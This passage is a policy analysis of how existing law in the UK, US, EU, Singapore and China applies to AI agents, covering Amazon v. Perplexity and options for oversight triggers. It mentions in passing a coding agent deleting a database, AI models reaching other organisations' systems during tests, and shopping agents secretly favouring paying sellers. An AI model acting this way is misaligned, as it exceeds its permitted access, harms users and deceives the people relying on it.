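Britain has no general AI statute, so its regulators have to use the laws they already enforce. Four of them cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the competition authority (CMA), the financial regulator (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and Ofcom, which regulates communications. On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

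The message is that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of whoever deploys it. The ICO's director of technology regulation had made the same point on 8 October, when, Neely reports, he said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* concludes from a DRCF paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. However, the DRCF paper carries a disclaimer that it is not policy.

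A company cannot escape responsibility by blaming its agent, but this rule adds no new duty, so the company must still have broken a particular law. The CMA can act if an agent's maker misleads consumers, and since 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 the CMA published guidance for businesses that use agents, and that a single retail assistant could concern all four DRCF regulators. The FCA followed in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Its expectations extend to technology providers and social media platforms, but only for products in financial services.

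The regulators seem dissatisfied with what they learn before a launch. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about personal agents and set out what they expect of the firms selling them, according to the DRCF (2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open", which suggests that they have no right to inspect agents before release. Loosemore also objects that nobody senior in government has said how public services will deal with citizens' agents, where a mistake could lose someone a benefit instead of a refund.

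In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, whatever technology they involve. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. For example, if a company promises that its phone assistant never spends money without confirmation, the FTC could check whether the assistant behaves that way. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

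The FTC said in 2024 that existing law has no exemption for AI. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold software for automated sales calls, over allegedly false promises about earnings and refunds. But in December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. These cases suggest the FTC will more readily pursue false claims about an agent than a design that makes harm easy.

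Section 5 may cover some conflicts of interest, such as a shopping agent that secretly favours sellers who pay its maker. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) reports that there is currently no requirement to disclose such conflicts. There may be no specific disclosure rule, but hiding a paid preference could still be deceptive. However, somebody has to notice it first, and individuals cannot sue under Section 5.

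### Amazon v. Perplexity

A browser agent often has its user's permission to access a website but not the site owner's. The main US law on unauthorised access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and some victims can sue.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. According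 to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of the site that require a login.

Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet agent in November 2025. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was a helpful precedent for Amazon. The court held that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had given that company their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet's agent from Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reported. About a week later, the Ninth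 Circuit suspended her order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

One appeals judge said at the hearing that the CFAA, a 1986 law, was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a news report on Stockopedia. On 4 August the court vacated the injunction on a narrow ground. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court reasoned that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person. The user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did, so the user was the one who accessed the site. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of people who merely used an AI-assisted browser.

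The result therefore depended on which computer made the connection, not on how much the assistant decided for itself. If a system assistant operates a ride app from its owner's phone, the same reasoning probably protects its maker. An agent that logs in from its maker's data centre looks more like the company that Facebook shut out. Two agents that behave identically could thus be treated differently because of where they run. That is sensible for a law about breaking into computers, but strange if the concern is what agents do.

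The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, who may now be the ones exposed to a claim.

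On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. It lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Both moves rest on contract law. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords.

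Whichever side wins, the dispute is about Amazon's control over its website. An agent that Amazon allowed on the site could still repeatedly order the wrong thing without breaching the CFAA.

### Who has to watch the agent?

| Law | Trigger | Duty before any harm |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes injury, property damage or loss of private data | None |
| GDPR | Automated processing of personal data | Secure the data; assess processing that is likely to be high-risk |
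| Cyber Resilience Act | A connectable product on the EU market | Assess and reduce cybersecurity risks, mostly from December 2027 |
| UK consumer law and Section 5 of the FTC Act | Unfair or misleading treatment of consumers | Avoid misleading claims and unfair practices |
| CFAA | Access to a computer without authorisation | Stay out |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring oversight in advance. Before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, a controller must assess its impact, and it must review the assessment if the risk changes. Systematic ranking of job applicants would normally need such an assessment. But the employer carries it out itself, need not publish it, and has to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk remains after its precautions. The assessment also concerns risks to people, so it will be of little use for judging an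 agent that could empty a company's bank account.

Liability encourages companies to take care beforehand if the law makes them pay for the harm. A manufacturer that expects to pay for deleted photos, for example, has a reason to test its assistant. The incentive is weakest for purely financial losses and for damage to businesses' data, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover and for which vendors can often exclude or cap liability in their contracts. These are also the losses an office agent is most likely to cause.

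If the invoice agent pays the same supplier twice, the company can ask for its money back and perhaps sue the vendor. None of the laws in the table requires anyone to limit how much the agent can pay, check its payments as it makes them, or tell a regulator about the mistake.

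## Would a legal definition of an agent, or rules tied to its actions, work better?

Rules tied to actions would cover more of the accidents described so far than a legal definition of an agent, but they would also cover an automatic "thank you" email. A definition would exclude that email, but it would put an agent that files meeting notes in the same class as one that pays suppliers. Combining the two would remove the worst errors of each. Some people would rather keep the present definitions and add guidance, or give every agent an identity traceable to a responsible person.

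### Keep the definitions and add guidance

The European Commission thinks its current definitions cover agents, so guidance can deal with whatever is new about them. The best argument for this comes from Nannini and colleagues, who defend technology-neutral law on the grounds that a definition built around one design would soon become outdated and would treat an agent that screens CVs the same as one that summarises meetings.

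Guidance can be quite specific about agents without a statutory definition. On 18 February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published 71 pages on how the GDPR applies to them. As Nannini and colleagues report, it adopted a "rule of 2" that security engineers had developed. Without human oversight, an agent should not do all three of the following:

- process input from untrusted sources
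- access sensitive data
- take autonomous action that affects individuals

A hiring assistant that reads strangers' CVs, stores their personal details and rejects some of them does all three, so a person should oversee it. If it only drafted rejections for a recruiter to send, it would arguably do only two. South Korea's privacy commission has also chosen guidance. According to Digital Today, it planned to prepare standards in June 2026 for how agents process personal data.

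But guidance can only explain duties that already exist. The Spanish rule interprets data protection law, so it doesn't help a company whose invoice agent pays the same bill twice. The Commission also couldn't use guidelines to require a stop button on an office agent that isn't high-risk, because no article of the AI Act requires one. The Cyber Resilience Act can require such an agent to be secure, but Nannini and colleagues concede that no EU law requires its maker to ensure beforehand that it does no harm in normal operation.

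### Define agents as a category

Singapore and China both have official descriptions of an agent. Singapore's comes from the framework its digital ministry launched at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the May 2026 version, IMDA accepts that there is "no consensus" on what an agent is and describes common features instead. It says agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal the user has set.

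The system assistant fits this description well. A fixed workflow does not, even if one step calls a language model, because a person has done all the planning. The Singaporean text therefore distinguishes the two, whereas Article 3(1) of the AI Act treats them alike. However, "usually" and "some degree" would be hard to enforce in a binding rule. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

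China has gone further towards treating agents as a separate category. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy document on agents that defines them as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

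The system assistant is an easy case here too. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters, an official gives mobile phone assistants as a leading example of agent products. The fixed workflow is harder to classify. It detects a new application, checks a condition and sends an email, which could loosely count as perception, decision-making and interaction, but the word "autonomous" probably excludes it. In the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside a translation, that word comes before the whole list, so the decision-making has to be autonomous as well. But the definition doesn't explain what makes a decision autonomous.

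The definition also joins its five abilities with "and", so a system that lacks one of them may not count as an agent. A hiring assistant that erases its notes after each vacancy might lack memory, and a vendor could argue that it is therefore not an agent. It would be perverse if erasing notes, a precaution against drift, took an agent outside the rules. A regulator could answer that the assistant still remembers its earlier steps while it works on a vacancy.

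Under the Chinese document, how strictly the government regulates a product depends on its field, not on whether it is an agent. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, agents in sensitive sectors may face filing requirements, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the authorities will rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An office agent that deletes customer records is therefore regulated more lightly, much as it is in the EU.

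One part of the document addresses autonomy directly, calling for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. Users should keep the right to know about decisions the agent makes alone and to overrule it. This could be useful for a phone assistant, but the document doesn't assign particular decisions to the three groups, so it doesn't settle whether ordering light bulbs needs authorisation.

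The main weakness of a separate legal category for agents is that vendors can design around it. If a law covers software that plans its own steps, a vendor can fix the order of the steps and let the model choose among a hundred branches. The first definition in California's failed SB 1106 required technical features that many agents lack, so it would have excluded them even without such a redesign. Even a well-drafted definition would do little to distinguish agents by risk, because an agent that files notes and an agent that makes payments both plan their own steps.

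### Attach duties to what the software can do

Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers inventory an agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider then identifies which laws apply to each action. For example, a personal assistant that drafts replies to email processes personal data and the content of private communications, and EU law protects the two separately.

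Nannini and colleagues also propose using the inventory while the agent runs. Each action belongs to a type of decision, each type to a business process and each process to a field, and an action inherits the risk rating of the levels above it. The software adjusts that rating for the circumstances and sets how closely a person should supervise. The invoice agent might pay a regular supplier €40 without approval, but stop before sending €40,000 to a bank account it has never used.

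Nannini and colleagues present this as a method for complying with existing law and don't go as far as making it a trigger for new duties. IMDA's advice comes closer to such a trigger because it recommends human approval at significant points, including irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

At least one company already sorts its agent's work in this way. Dayos, which sells automation software, told IMDA that it scored each type of internal IT request its agent handles by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic.

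| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | Resolve it with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connection between programs | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Change to security settings | Nothing |

The case study comes from the company itself and doesn't report how many mistakes the agent made, but it does show that a business can grade actions without first defining an agent.

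A serious problem with a legal list of actions is that it could cover ordinary software, which has deleted records and sent emails for decades. A list also works poorly for agents that operate a screen. IMDA points out that such an agent can do anything a person can do with a computer and a browser, so the list for a phone's system assistant could have to include everything its owner can do on the phone.

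### Two triggers and four examples

The two sentences below are illustrations written for this comparison, and no legislature has proposed either. The first defines an agent:

*These duties apply to the provider of software in which an AI model can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.*

The second lists actions:

*These duties apply to the provider of software that can spend money, delete records, contact people or run code without a person approving the action.*

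| Example | Definition of an agent | List of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring assistant | Covered | Covered, because it emails applicants |
| Connector | Not covered, although it can delete appointments | Covered, although its maker can't control why an agent deletes something |
| System assistant | Covered, even for harmless tasks | Covered, because it can buy things and send messages |
| Fixed workflow without a model | Not covered, even if a badly written rule deletes the wrong records | Covered, even if it only sends a "thank you" email |
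| Fixed workflow with one model step | Not covered | Covered, unless a person approves the email |

The definition makes fewer mistakes on these examples. Leaving out the connector is less serious than it seems, because the definition covers the provider of the agent that uses it, and that provider could be required to limit what the agent can delete. The error with the badly written rule is a bigger problem for a customer who loses her records, since she loses as much as if an agent had deleted them. But the company could have read the rule beforehand and seen what it would do.

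The list of actions rightly covers the hiring assistant, but only because the assistant sends email. Its ranking does applicants the most harm, and ranking is not on the list. If the vendor removed the email function, the list would no longer cover the assistant, even though recruiters would still reject the people it ranked lowest. The definition might not cover that version either, because an assistant that only scores CVs hardly carries out a series of actions. Neither the definition nor the list could therefore replace the rules on high-risk uses or the US laws on automated decisions.

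A combined trigger would apply when an AI model can choose to take one of the four listed actions without a person's approval. It would exclude the agent that only files notes and the "thank you" email, which no model chooses to send. It would include the invoice agent, the system assistant, the hiring assistant that sends emails and a coding agent like the one that deleted Lemkin's database. Agents that run on deterministic rules would still not be covered. That seems acceptable if it keeps out every payroll program and mailing list, provided the duties are modest, such as keeping a record of deletions and providing a way to stop the agent.

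Vendors would still test the limits of the word "approving". An employee who clicks "yes" to a plan for settling the month's invoices has arguably approved every payment in it without looking at any of them. But if every payment requires a click, people get constant requests and stop reading them. IMDA calls this alert fatigue and suggests checking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

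### Register agents or give them identities

The remaining option is to make agents traceable, whatever the law calls them. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other software can verify, and linking that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user, and that user should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves. A central catalogue would list every agent in the organisation and its permissions.

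If the shop whose office agent merged two customers' records had followed this advice, its database would show that the agent made the change, which employee it was working for and who was responsible for it. The customer who lost her warranty history would still not receive a notice, but if she complained, the shop could find out what had happened.

China is trying to do this across whole industries. The May document proposes exploring registration platforms that record agents' digital identities, declared capabilities and developers. In June, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on a national standard for connecting agents, meant to reduce costs and encourage businesses to adopt agents as well as to improve security. The standard covers the whole process from registration and issuing credentials to calls to outside services, according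 to *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a pact on developing agents (*Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). The first of its eight measures covers verification and trust mechanisms. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Vahtras (2026) argues for a registration framework to close an "accountability gap".

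An identity shows who is responsible for an agent, but a registered agent can still do damage, such as emptying a database. Identities can also be false. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which attackers impersonated someone else to agents already in use. When a system assistant uses a shop's app through the account of the assistant's owner, the shop may see the owner's identity but not the assistant's.

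A duty to register agents would also again raise the question of what an agent is, since somebody has to decide which programs to register. Tying identities to access would avoid this, because a rule could require any program that changes a company's records to have its own credentials, whether it is an agent, a connector or a script. Nannini and colleagues suggest issuing credentials only for the action an agent is about to take, which would limit the damage it could do and leave a record of what it did.

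A company's catalogue also has to include agents the company didn't ask for. MSD, a drug company, deals with these by restricting agentic features in subscription software to the vendor's own product by default. If an update adds an agent to its HR program, the agent can't reach the finance system until someone at MSD allows it. This suits agents added to existing software better than any other measure in IMDA's framework, and a company can adopt it without waiting for new laws.

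### Will the EU revise the Act?

Calls for stronger oversight of agents go back at least to October 2025, when the Europe Technology Policy Committee of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, published a brief on the systemic risks of agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the committee questioned whether existing oversight mechanisms were adequate.

The debate became more urgent in September 2026, after several AI companies disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the legal powers exist but wanted more resources for the AI Office and clearer rules. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher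 in Brussels, was less sure. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation built on ideas such as "placing on the market", which fit poorly when a model causes an accident before its release.

That dispute is about powerful models in testing, so the spokesperson's answer does not settle whether the rules are adequate for an agent in office software. The difficulty Gori describes doesn't arise for office software, which is already on the market. But the Act's reliance on a single moment of sale is also a problem for office agents, because their permissions can change later.

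Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether to add new areas to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission could use that report to propose duties for agents that spend money or delete records. But those duties would fit awkwardly into Annex III, because the annex is organized by field and an agent can delete records in any field.
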